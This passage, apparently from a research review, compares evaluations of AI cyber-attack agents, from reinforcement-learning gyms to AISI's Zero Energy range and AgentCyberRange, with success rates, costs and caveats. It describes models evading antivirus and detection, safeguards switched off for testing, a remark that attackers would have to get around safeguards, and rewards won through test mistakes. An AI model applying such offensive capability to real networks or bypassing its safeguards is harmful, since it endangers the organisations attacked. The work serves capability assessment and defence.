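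*Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (2026) reports a similar advantage for language models over Double Q-learning, a version of Q-learning designed to reduce overestimates. The Double Q-learning agent trained for 15 to 29 minutes on each network and failed to find the best attack in four of the five AI-generated networks. The best language-model-based attacker had a compromise rate of 94.5 per cent across six networks. Because the Double Q-learning agent trained so briefly, the comparison doesn't show what a well-trained policy could have done.

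A language model may do well in a gym because it has general knowledge of networks or because that particular game was in its training data. Only the general knowledge would help on a real network. When GPT-4 was released in March 2023, CyberBattleSim's code, including the definition of the chain, had been public for almost two years, so GPT-4's training data may have contained the solution. GPT-4 almost certainly had not memorised NetSecGame, which was new. But NetSecGame's code was public by the time gpt-oss-120b appeared in 2025, so that model could have memorised the game. Changing the addresses doesn't rule this out, because the layout and the route to the data stay the same.

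Neither NetSecGame study reports a test for memorisation. Researchers could test for it by writing scenarios after a model's training has ended and keeping them private. They could also change a rule so that the usual attack no longer works, and see whether the model tries a different one. Giving the services meaningless names would instead test whether the model relies on what the names mean. If it does, it would do worse, but knowing what the names mean is useful on a real network.

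Even a language model that has never seen a gym's code has an advantage in that gym, because designers build gyms around the standard steps of an intrusion. NetSecGame has five types of attack action: scan a network, find services, exploit a service, find data, and send the data out. Security textbooks give them in roughly that order. A language model has already learned the order before its first episode, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent needs thousands of episodes to learn it from a reward at the end. A perfect score in such a game is therefore weaker evidence of attack skill than it would be if the agent had to carry out each step itself.

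### Where each kind of agent gets stuck

*No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested attackers in CAGE 4 and in two Cyberwheel networks, with 200 episodes per attacker in each setting. Each attacker had a planner, which chose a tactic, a part of the network and a level of risk, and an executor, which turned this plan into one action at a time. Either both parts were neural networks trained with PPO or both were language models with no further training.

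An attack counted as successful if it disrupted at least one machine. The table shows results for the best of three trained attackers in each setting and for all three language-model attackers. Foundation-Sec and DeepHat are small models specialised in security.

| Setting | Best trained policy | gpt-oss | Foundation-Sec | DeepHat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4 | 78.5% | 2.0% | 18.0% | 0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 machines | 81.0% | 33.5% | 50.5% | 0% |
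| Cyberwheel, 1,010 machines | 0% | 19.5% | 55.0% | 0% |

Every attacker captured at least one machine in every episode, but the language models mostly failed to do damage afterward. In CAGE 4, gpt-oss gained full control of a machine in all 200 episodes but disrupted something in only four. The trained policies had been rewarded for the defender's losses, so they had learned which actions hurt this defender, while the language models had no such practice.

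In the largest network, the trained policies had the opposite problem. They discovered between 21 and 50 machines per episode but gained full control of a machine in at most 3.5 per cent of episodes. Foundation-Sec did so in 91 per cent, so the network itself wasn't the obstacle. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that language models do better where an attack depends on tactical knowledge that the reward never supplies. But their Cyberwheel reward gave 20 points for privilege escalation and 5 for discovering a machine. An agent in a network of 1,010 machines can collect the smaller reward many times, so the policies may have kept discovering machines instead of escalating privileges. The researchers didn't systematically test other rewards, so the failure may be due more to this reward than to reinforcement learning.

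The two Cyberwheel networks also differed in connectivity and episode length, as well as size. The larger one had no connections between subnets, so the attacker could not leave the one it started in, and its episodes lasted 150 steps instead of 100. The result shows that the ranking can reverse between settings, but not that language models generally gain as networks grow. The language models were also small by the standards of late 2026, and the strongest current models might well close the gap in CAGE 4.

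Language-model defenders show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) used language models as defenders in CAGE 4, either as the whole team or as one defender alongside four trained ones. According to Shaikh and colleagues, the all-language-model teams did substantially worse than trained policies.

### Planning an attack and carrying it out

In a gym, choosing an action is almost the same as carrying it out, but on real machines a model can have the right plan and still type the wrong command. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) separated planning from execution in *Incalmo*. They built MHBench, a set of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each, some inspired by real breaches.

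The researchers first let models attack ten of the networks by writing their own commands. The best system ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with a prompt written with an expert. It got data out of one database in a network modelled on the 2017 Equifax breach and some data out of a network with four layers, but nothing from the other eight. The researchers then broke each attack into the tasks a human team would need to complete, such as gaining access to a certain server. The models completed only 1 to 30 per cent of these tasks, depending on the model.

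Errors of this kind compound. An agent that gets each task right 90 per cent of the time, with no second chances, completes an attack of ten tasks in a row only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). The agents also worked on irrelevant tasks, used fragile methods to keep access to captured machines, and filled their prompts with old output.

In Incalmo, the language model chooses a high-level task, such as infecting a particular machine, and no longer writes the commands. A specialised program called a task agent carries out the task. Other programs record what the attacker has found, work out possible routes and keep track of the machines it controls. The model can retrieve this information when needed, so the prompt stays short.

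Using Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo obtained at least one critical asset in 37 of the 40 networks, while the best system without Incalmo did so in three using the same model. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model use. A much smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, also succeeded in most networks. Singer and colleagues conclude that the interface mattered more than model size.

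These results are good evidence that execution was the main obstacle for models of that generation, but weaker evidence that the models plan well. An attack counts as successful if it obtains a single asset, even if the network has many. The attacks also use known vulnerabilities, and people wrote the task agents that exploit them. Testing a random or scripted planner with the same task agents would show how hard the remaining decisions are.

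Incalmo also brings back much of the gyms' design. Its language model chooses from a set of abstract actions, and software translates them into real commands, as in the NASimEmu and PenGym experiments. But the model had not been trained on these networks or on simulations of them. In effect, it took over the task that gym-trained policies handle worst, coping with an unfamiliar network. Producing the commands was hardest for the language model, and people supplied the software that does this.

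Patel, Dunsin and colleagues (2026), in *PentestChain*, give the model even less to do. Their system looks up most exploits in a fixed table of 41 entries and uses a small language model mainly for labelling and ranking. They justify this by citing earlier research, which repeatedly found that small and medium-sized models often describe an attack correctly but can't carry it out with tools. Better-structured tools recover much of the lost performance.

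A trained policy can do the execution instead. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness* (2026), a language model sets the direction of a CAGE 4 attack every 20 steps, and a policy trained with PPO picks each action. This hybrid is useful only if the executor follows the plan. In the CAGE 4 attacker that Shaikh and colleagues trained, the plans made no difference. When the researchers scrambled them, the executor took each action exactly as many times as before.

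### Training language models on attacks that a program can check

The simplest way to make a language model better at these tasks is to train it to imitate successful attacks. According to *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a survey of language-model attackers, Rigaki and others trained a model called Hackphyr on examples made for network security. The 7-billion-parameter model runs on a single graphics card, and the survey reports that it matched GPT-4.

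Ondřej and colleagues tried a version of this in NetSecGame. They recorded games played by gpt-oss-120b and kept 13,109 useful actions from the games it won. They trained much smaller models to choose actions in the same way, while gpt-oss-120b still analysed the situation for them. The combined agent won 52 per cent of its games on both familiar and unfamiliar addresses, so it generalised well across this narrow change. However, it won far less often than gpt-oss-120b itself.

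Imitation can teach a model only what somebody has already done. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training reinforces the ones that work. This suits security tasks because a program can often check success without anyone judging whether the commands looked sensible. For example, the designer hides a secret string on the target machine, and an attempt gets a reward of 1 if the model submits the right string and 0 if it doesn't.

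One widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt the same task several times. It then compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with those of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) ÷ standard deviation(r).

Training makes the text of attempts with a positive A more likely and the text of those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight fail, every difference from the mean is zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

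This is the familiar problem of late rewards, but a language model's general knowledge can let it succeed occasionally before training. If it succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts, about a third of such groups contain at least one success, compared with less than 1 per cent for an agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. This makes reinforcement learning practical on tasks where an untrained policy might never receive a reward.

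The gyms' other problems also return. A model may find the secret string through a mistake in the test instead of the intended attack, and the checking program will still reward it. It may also learn habits that work only on one designer's tasks, so researchers need to test it on new types of task, not just new copies of the ones it practised on. The imitation results from NetSecGame don't settle how much reinforcement learning would add on new types of task, because only the addresses changed there.

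### The case for and against abstract gyms

Supporters of gym-trained agents argue first that these agents use fewer resources and are easier to control. The language models in Shaikh and colleagues' CAGE 4 tests used between 102,000 and 217,000 tokens (pieces of text) per episode, while the trained policies used none. Training a defender against such an attacker for 10,000 episodes would take between one and two billion tokens. Besides the risk of refusals mentioned earlier, Saika and colleagues note that researchers can inspect a trained policy, though they concede that such policies are brittle when the network changes.

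Hicks and colleagues make a different argument, from defence research. They consider it a unique advantage of reinforcement learning that an agent can learn a goal purely from interaction, without relying on human knowledge. They think this is especially important in defence, because attackers often exploit the assumptions people made when setting up a system. This is a fair point about the learning method, but a gym also contains its designers' assumptions. A defender trained in one can discover new ways to use the available actions, but it can't discover a kind of attack that the designers left out.

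The opposing view is that abstract tests now miss what matters most. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* that public benchmarks often leave out the structure of a real intrusion, in which an attacker has to find exposed services, get in, gather information and spread from machine to machine. Their criticism is mainly of benchmarks built around single puzzles or vulnerabilities. Gyms include the sequence of steps but leave out the work of making each one succeed, which is where the models in the Incalmo study failed. Patel and colleagues similarly complain that trained policies rarely transfer from simulation to the exact output of tools on a live machine.

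The critics are right that the gyms can't measure what the best attack agents can do. A game with five types of action can't show whether a model can write a working command, and a high score in it may reflect textbook knowledge. The gyms are still clearly useful for training defenders, because a learner needs far more practice than a language-model attacker can affordably provide. They also suit controlled experiments. Ondřej and colleagues could change only the addresses and see which agents failed, which would be much harder on a realistic network.

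## What do cyber ranges add, and what have they found?

In a cyber range, unlike in most gyms, the agent has to write real commands, get exploits to run against real software and work out which machines matter. In March 2026, no model had yet finished a 32-step attack on a small, weakly protected network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. By December, two models had broken into a much better protected AISI network in every run they completed. Nobody was defending either network, and a faulty router in the second one let the attacker skip an intended stage.

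### How a range test works

AISI used to adapt public capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained puzzles where the solver breaks into a program or machine and retrieves a hidden string. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), these puzzles were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing how defenders monitor their systems. AISI therefore built custom ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

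Narrow tasks have also become too easy for newer models. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute's suite of narrow tasks includes six that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so those tasks can't measure further improvement.

A range test usually goes as follows:

1. The evaluators start a fresh copy of the network, with real operating systems and services.
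2. They give the model a starting machine with penetration-testing tools, and an objective such as control of a certain server.
3. A harness runs the model's commands and returns the output.
4. The evaluators, or a program, check which milestones the model has reached, such as control of another machine.
5. The run ends when the model reaches the objective, stops by itself or uses up its budget of tokens, steps or hours.
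6. The evaluators reset the network and repeat the test, because the same model can do well in one run and badly in the next.

Evaluators can report the share of milestones reached or the share of runs that reach the objective, and the two can differ widely. A model that completes 24 of 32 steps in every run scores 75 per cent by milestones and zero by completed runs. Milestones are more informative while models are weak, because they distinguish an agent stuck at the second step from one stuck at the thirtieth. But designers can only list milestones in advance if they know the attack route, so milestone scoring suits ranges where they have planted one.

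In AISI's tests on its 32-step range, the model learned whether it had finished the whole attack but got no signal about partial progress.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The 32-step range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 hosts in which the designers planted a route to the objective. The model starts with access to the network, so the range, like CyberBattleSim, doesn't test whether an attacker could get in from outside. AISI's estimates of the time a human expert would need are 14 hours in one report and 20 in another, so any comparison with human working time is approximate.

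The best run that AISI reported in March 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the version tested first succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

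Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can finish the attack, but too few to estimate precisely how often it will. For 6 successes out of 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 31 to 83 per cent, and for 3 out of 10 from about 11 to 60 per cent. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger, because it was a second network that no model had solved before.

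### Steps and the logarithm of compute

The number of steps that models complete on The Last Ones has grown roughly with the logarithm of the tokens they spend. If n is the number of steps and T the number of tokens, the relation is

n(T) ≈ a + b log₁₀ T,

where a and b depend on the model. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds about b steps. A model that completed 8 steps with 1 million tokens and 12 with 10 million would be expected to complete 16 with 100 million. The first four extra steps would take 9 million more tokens and the next four 90 million. One plausible reason is that later steps are harder and need many more failed attempts. The relation also has to break down eventually, because the range has only 32 steps.

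McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined whether models were still improving when their budget ran out. They used five runs for each of five models, with a limit of 100 million tokens. With y as the average share of steps completed, they measured growth at the limit as

g = [y(100 million) − y(50 million)] ÷ log₁₀ 2,

which gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They counted a model as levelling off if g was below one percentage point. Three of the five models were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, apparently because it could not do the next steps at all. Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top.

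That threshold is easy to pass. One extra step in one of five runs raises the average by 1 ÷ (5 × 32), or 0.6 percentage points, which makes g about 2.1. A model could therefore count as "still improving" because one run gained one step in the second half of its budget. The finding is some evidence that 100 million tokens was too small a budget to reveal some models' limits, but it gives little indication of how much further they would have got.

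The same study found clearer growth on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, where all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models solved more tasks, more reliably, and generally with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues could not separate these effects on The Last Ones because it is only one task. They recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets, since a single low budget can make a capable model look weak.

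Even with logarithmic growth, buying more tokens can be worthwhile for an attacker because they are cheap compared with skilled labour. The median cost of a successful attack on AISI's hardest range was $168 for 73.1 million tokens. At that rate, a billion tokens would cost about $2,300.

### Zero Energy

That range, Zero Energy, is the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit an attack path that nobody planted.

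A model that finishes The Last Ones has followed a route that the range's designers knew about. Security specialists had tried to leave no route in Zero Energy, so a model that succeeds there must have found something they overlooked.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network as having three separate Active Directory forests, one each for corporate systems, management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows networks, and a forest is its outermost administrative unit. An administrator in one forest has no automatic rights in another, so an intruder who took over the corporate systems would still have to find a way into research. Administrators also have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection software looks for malicious activity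 on the machines.

The model starts on a Linux machine with network access but no account in any of the company's domains. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. To prove it has succeeded, it must recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the stored password) of that domain's built-in administrator account. The model receives this objective and no other guidance.

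| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

All three are OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's missing twelfth run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 per cent on this network. That is far more reliable than any model's performance on The Last Ones earlier in the year.

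According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and on the internals of network protocols and operating systems. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The gyms exclude this kind of work by design.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the network was not open to every capable model. The two models differ much less on short tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, reports average success rates of 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated network attacks. In finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the rates were 100 and 85 per cent.

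Small differences on single tasks can compound over a long attack, though retries reduce the effect. It's also possible that Zero Energy required one or two discoveries that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't make, however many attempts it had.

### How much the caveats matter

The router fault is the most serious problem for any claim about models breaking into the network. AISI had accidentally misconfigured the router, so a model could make its connections appear to come from inside the network. It could then reach protected internal services and the domain controllers that manage logins without first taking over the outward-facing machines.

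Even with the router fault, the model still had to defeat the hardened services it could now reach. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, then access alone was not enough. The result is stronger evidence that the models can attack well-protected services from inside a network than that they can get past its outer machines, although real networks also have misconfigured routers and finding one is a legitimate attack skill. Repeating the test with the router repaired would show how much the fault mattered.

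The lack of a security team matters most for claims about real organisations. Zero Energy ran automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the intrusion. If a security team had a 5 per cent chance each hour of finding the attacker and ending the attack, a 15.4-hour attack would finish with probability 0.95¹⁵·⁴, or about 45 per cent, and a 42.6-hour attack with probability of about 11 per cent. Both models had perfect records in the range, but under this assumption their success rates would differ widely and neither would succeed reliably.

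A model might act more quietly if it knew that somebody was watching, but there is little sign that models have recently become better at avoiding detection. In Irregular's evasion tests, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51, although Astra was much better at breaking into Zero Energy. The experiments with AI defenders described earlier also suggest that responding to an attack can make it take much longer.

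AISI turned off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they didn't work well on the virtual machines. Credential Guard keeps certain login secrets separate from the rest of the operating system, so without it, an intruder who captures one machine can more easily steal credentials for others. Turning off these protections could have made the attack much easier if the models relied on stolen credentials, or made no difference if they attacked the services directly.

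The missing security updates are a smaller concern. The systems had updates only up to some point before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. An attack that used a flaw fixed in the meantime would fail on an up-to-date network. But many organisations take at least that long to install updates, so the range was not unusually out of date.

The effect of the network's size and design is harder to judge. The network was small, and a larger one would give the attacker more to search but also more activity to hide in. It ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services to manage logins. It also had no real users who could be tricked into giving access and no build-up of old systems to add weaknesses. Zero Energy may therefore have been harder to attack than a typical company of the same size, at least until somebody at that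 company noticed the attack.

AISI also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with attacks. This doesn't weaken the evidence about what the models can do, but a member of the public using the released version should not expect the same result. To get it, an attacker would have to get around the safeguards or obtain a comparable model without them.

Finally, the models only had to recover one password hash. That hash gives an attacker a great deal of power, but the models did not then have to find valuable research, get it out or keep their access. But AISI thinks a better harness, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the models' performance, so the times and costs in the table are not the best an attacker could achieve.

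The result also bears on OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model meets it if it can, without human help, develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from only a high-level goal. According to Constantin, AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. Zero Energy is fairly direct evidence for the second condition, but it covers one network with some of its protections off, not many real critical systems.

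Irregular reached a more limited conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, finding that the model could pose meaningful risks to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This is compatible with the Zero Energy result, because "hardened" covers a wide range of protections, some of which Zero Energy lacked. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) is less reserved, telling all organisations that the progress of frontier models has changed their risks.

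### AgentCyberRange

Attack agents look much less impressive on AgentCyberRange, which Liu and colleagues released in June 2026. Unlike AISI's ranges, it is open to other researchers and covers many targets. One part has 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities. Of these, 18 had not been publicly disclosed, 56 were already public, and the researchers added 36. The other part tests post-exploitation, meaning what an attacker does after gaining a foothold, on eight networks with 156 internal hosts.

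Only 43 of the 156 hosts belong to an attack path. The other 113 waste the attacker's time, as most machines on a real network would. Some hosts restart periodically, so the attacker needs a way to regain access, and some run antivirus software. A few networks also have an AI defender that reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans.

Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and harness, giving each three attempts per task. They allowed 150 steps for a web task and 500 for a post-exploitation task, with a two-hour limit for each. A program confirmed that a machine had been captured by checking for a marker that only somebody with sufficient access could reach. The table gives the average over the three attempts and, in brackets, the share of targets captured in at least one of them.

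| Model | Web vulnerabilities | Post-exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% (28.2%) | 31.7% (43.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% (26.4%) | 15.0% (22.0%) |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% (20.9%) | 13.0% (19.5%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% (18.2%) | 12.2% (19.5%) |
| GLM 5.1 | 8.2% (15.5%) | 11.4% (19.5%) |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% (8.2%) | 5.7% (12.2%) |

The differences between the two figures in each cell show how much luck was involved. In one attempt on a message-handling service, GPT-5.5 used a standard toolkit and failed, but in another it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine. Claude Opus 4.7's post-exploitation score excludes 12 trials in which the model refused to continue, so it measures only what the model did when it cooperated, which a user could not count on it to do.

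Most of the web failures happened because the agents didn't find the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 found 35 per cent of the vulnerabilities two interactions from the starting page, but 11 per cent of those six away. Telling the agents which pages were vulnerable raised one agent's success rate by almost 22 percentage points.

On the internal networks, agents spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness and failed to follow up their successes. In one network, the attacker was supposed to take over an internal wiki, search it for credentials, use them to read a program's source code, and find a flaw there. The agents captured the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they never found the rest of the path. A gym in which each exploit automatically yields a credential would hide this failure.

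When antivirus software removed an agent's malicious file, the agent could alter it and regain access. But agents also repeatedly triggered honeypots, which are fake services meant to expose intruders, and left warnings in the logs. The score counts captured machines and has no penalty for either. In an organisation with a competent security team, one visit to a honeypot could end the attack, so the 31.7 per cent figure probably overestimates success under observation.

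### Why the figures differ

It would be a mistake to read 31.7 per cent and 12 out of 12 as two measurements of the same ability.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | AgentCyberRange, post-exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
| Result | 6 of 10 | 12 of 12 | 31.7% |
| What counts | Runs that finish the attack | Runs that reach the objective | Share of targets captured |
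| Networks | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Compute | Up to 100 million tokens | Median of 73.1 million tokens | Up to 500 steps and two hours |

Much of the difference comes from the models. GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models available to Liu and colleagues, but even GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, failed on Zero Energy. The Astra models may miss fewer than the two thirds of AgentCyberRange's targets that earlier models missed.

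GPT-5.5 also took both tests. It finished The Last Ones in 30 per cent of its attempts and captured 31.7 per cent of the targets in AgentCyberRange. Because these figures measure different things, their similarity doesn't show that the tests are equally difficult. An agent that captured a third of the machines in every network would score about 33 per cent in AgentCyberRange, but would never finish an attack that needed all of them.

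The time limits matter even more. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so it would have scored zero out of 12 under AgentCyberRange's two-hour limit. The limit may have affected GPT-5.5 less, because its post-exploitation runs lasted 85 minutes on average. Some agents stopped early, treating the task as complete, and others may have run out of steps.

Hints helped the agent less than might be expected. The headline figures come from tests where it received only the address of the entry point. When GPT-5.5 also received a description of the network and its specific weaknesses, its post-exploitation score rose to 46.3 per cent. It still missed more than half of the targets, so finding the weaknesses was not its only difficulty. Its web score rose to 33.0 per cent when it was told which pages were vulnerable and what type of flaw each had.

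The design of the networks probably matters too. The agent's task in AgentCyberRange is to capture everything it can, and much of the network leads nowhere. Zero Energy has a single objective, so the agent can ignore any machine that doesn't help. A single objective is closer to what many real attackers want, but counting everything the agent captures gives more information about its weaknesses.

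### Scoring the whole campaign

Neither kind of score shows why an agent failed. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tries to show this by organising each test around an attack tree, a diagram of the alternative routes to an objective and the conditions for each step. The benchmark has three levels, in which a task tests one skill, a path tests a sequence of steps along one branch, and a campaign tests the full attack with several possible routes.

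The levels can give very different results for the same agent. Suppose that one route needs three steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, and another needs two steps, each with an 80 per cent chance. The agent completes the first route 72.9 per cent of the time and the second 64 per cent. If it can try the second after failing on the first, it reaches the objective with probability

1 − (1 − 0.729)(1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.90.

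The success rate on a single path therefore understates what this agent can do in a campaign. But the calculation assumes that the agent recognises a dead end and tries another route, and that its first failure hasn't alerted anyone. CyScenarioBench records failures of this kind, including choosing the wrong branch, following dead-end plans, and losing track of what has already happened. An agent that forgets it already has the right password needs a different remedy from one that can't write an exploit.

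Irregular builds the scenarios from real incidents and keeps them private, so models can't have memorised the solutions. Its networks include security tools that respond to the attacker, and simulated employees of varying caution whom the attacker can try to deceive. Irregular concedes that its measurements of errors in long attacks are still coarse, and that simulated organisations can't fully reproduce the people and defences of real ones. Because the scenarios are private, outsiders can't check whether the employees behave realistically.

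### Which gaps the ranges close

| Omission in many older gyms | What the ranges do about it |
|---|---|
| An exploit is a name with a chance of success | The agent has to make a real attack work |
| Repeated attempts get a fresh random draw | An attack on a properly patched flaw keeps failing |
| Nearly every service is exploitable | Most hosts in AgentCyberRange are not on an attack path |
| The agent knows every address or valid action | The agent has to discover them |
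| The attacker starts with a foothold | The Last Ones keeps this; Zero Energy tried to remove it, but the router fault weakened the test |
| Nobody responds to the attack | AISI's ranges keep this; AgentCyberRange and CyScenarioBench include some responses |
| There are no ordinary users | Zero Energy keeps this; CyScenarioBench simulates employees |
| The network resets after a failure | All of them keep this between runs |

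The biggest improvement is in carrying out an attack, because the model writes its own commands and no longer needs a layer to translate its choices for real tools.

Ranges are worse than the best gyms at testing a variety of networks. StochNASim generates a new network for every episode, whereas the Zero Energy result comes from repeated runs on one. Repeating a test 12 times gives a better estimate of how reliable a model is on that network, but doesn't show how it would do on a network with different software. A language model hasn't practised on the range the way a gym-trained policy practises on its network, so one success is better evidence of generalisation than it would be for the policy, though it still comes from a single network.

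It is hard to build a variety of ranges when each network takes months. Ranges can also become obsolete quickly, as Zero Energy did. The models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it, and Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Future models that also solve every run on Zero Energy will differ only in time and cost. When AISI reported the Mythos Preview results, it had already said that it was adding active defences to its tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test other companies' models too.

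## Does success in a test predict success against a real organisation?

Success in a test predicts the technical part of a real attack fairly well and the rest poorly. An agent that finds a flaw in a database program during a test can find the same flaw in a company's copy of that program. But most tests leave out the things that determine whether the agent could also get into the company and finish before somebody stopped it.

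### What an operation needs besides technical skill

The table lists six demands of a real operation and shows where, if anywhere, a test measures them.

| Demand | What the evaluators usually supply | Does any environment measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | The name of the target | Not the choice of organisation. AgentCyberRange measures the choice of machines within a network |
| First access | A machine or account inside the network | Partly, in AgentCyberRange's web applications and CyScenarioBench's simulated employees |
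| Staying unnoticed | A network that nobody watches | Partly, in CAGE 4, Irregular's evasion tasks and ranges with AI defenders. None covers hiding for months |
| Infrastructure | A machine to attack from, the tools and the model | No |
| Unfamiliar and changing systems | A network that rarely changes during the attack | Partly. Some gyms vary the layout, and some hosts in AgentCyberRange restart |
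| Cost of mistakes | A fresh copy of the network | Weakly. Gyms subtract points, and NetSecGame's defender can end the game |

Infrastructure includes the servers an attacker works from and, for an AI attacker, continued access to a model whose provider may close the account. No test covers infrastructure, probably because an evaluator can't let an agent pick a real victim or acquire servers by fraud.

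A range that supplies a foothold and has no defenders measures one factor in a longer product. Let a be the chance of getting in, u the chance of then finishing before the defenders evict the attacker, and t the chance of reaching the objective with enough access and time. The chance of success against one organisation is

P = a × u × t.

Suppose an agent has a perfect score in the range, so t is 1, but a is 0.2 and u is 0.5. It would succeed against a given organisation only 10 per cent of the time, so the score would be a poor forecast for any one organisation. But an attacker that doesn't mind which organisation it breaks into could try 30 of them. If the attempts were independent, the probability that at least one organisation would lose data is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent, which is close to what the agent achieved in the range.

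### Agents and professionals on a university network

The most direct evidence comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), in which ten professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in the live computer science networks of a large university. The networks had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets, seven of them open to the public. Every participant received a machine to attack from and an account with a student's permissions. The professionals earned $2,000 each for about ten hours of work.

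The researchers also entered a harness of their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to any number of sub-agents and a separate module checks findings before submission. They ran it for 16 hours and counted the first ten. Each participant's score was

S = Σ (TCᵢ + Wᵢ),

where TCᵢ is the technical complexity of finding and exploiting flaw i, and Wᵢ is its severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Participants who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it got less credit for complexity. The professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4.

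| Harness and model | Cybench puzzles solved | Live score | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, several models | – | 95.2 | 9 of 11 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | – | 38.6 | 4 of 7 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 | 4 of 7 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |
| Incalmo, GPT-5 | – | 0 | None |

The version of ARTEMIS that used several models beat nine of the ten professionals. It would still have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone, so the scoring formula doesn't explain its high rank.

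Scores on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, would not have predicted these results. GPT-5 solved about as many puzzles in ARTEMIS as in the older harness CyAgent, but on the live network it scored almost three times as high in ARTEMIS. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours, so much of the gap probably comes from how long each harness could keep working usefully, which short puzzles don't test. In CyAgent, GPT-5 also did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on the puzzles but worse on the live network, though with one live run each, this reversal could easily be chance.

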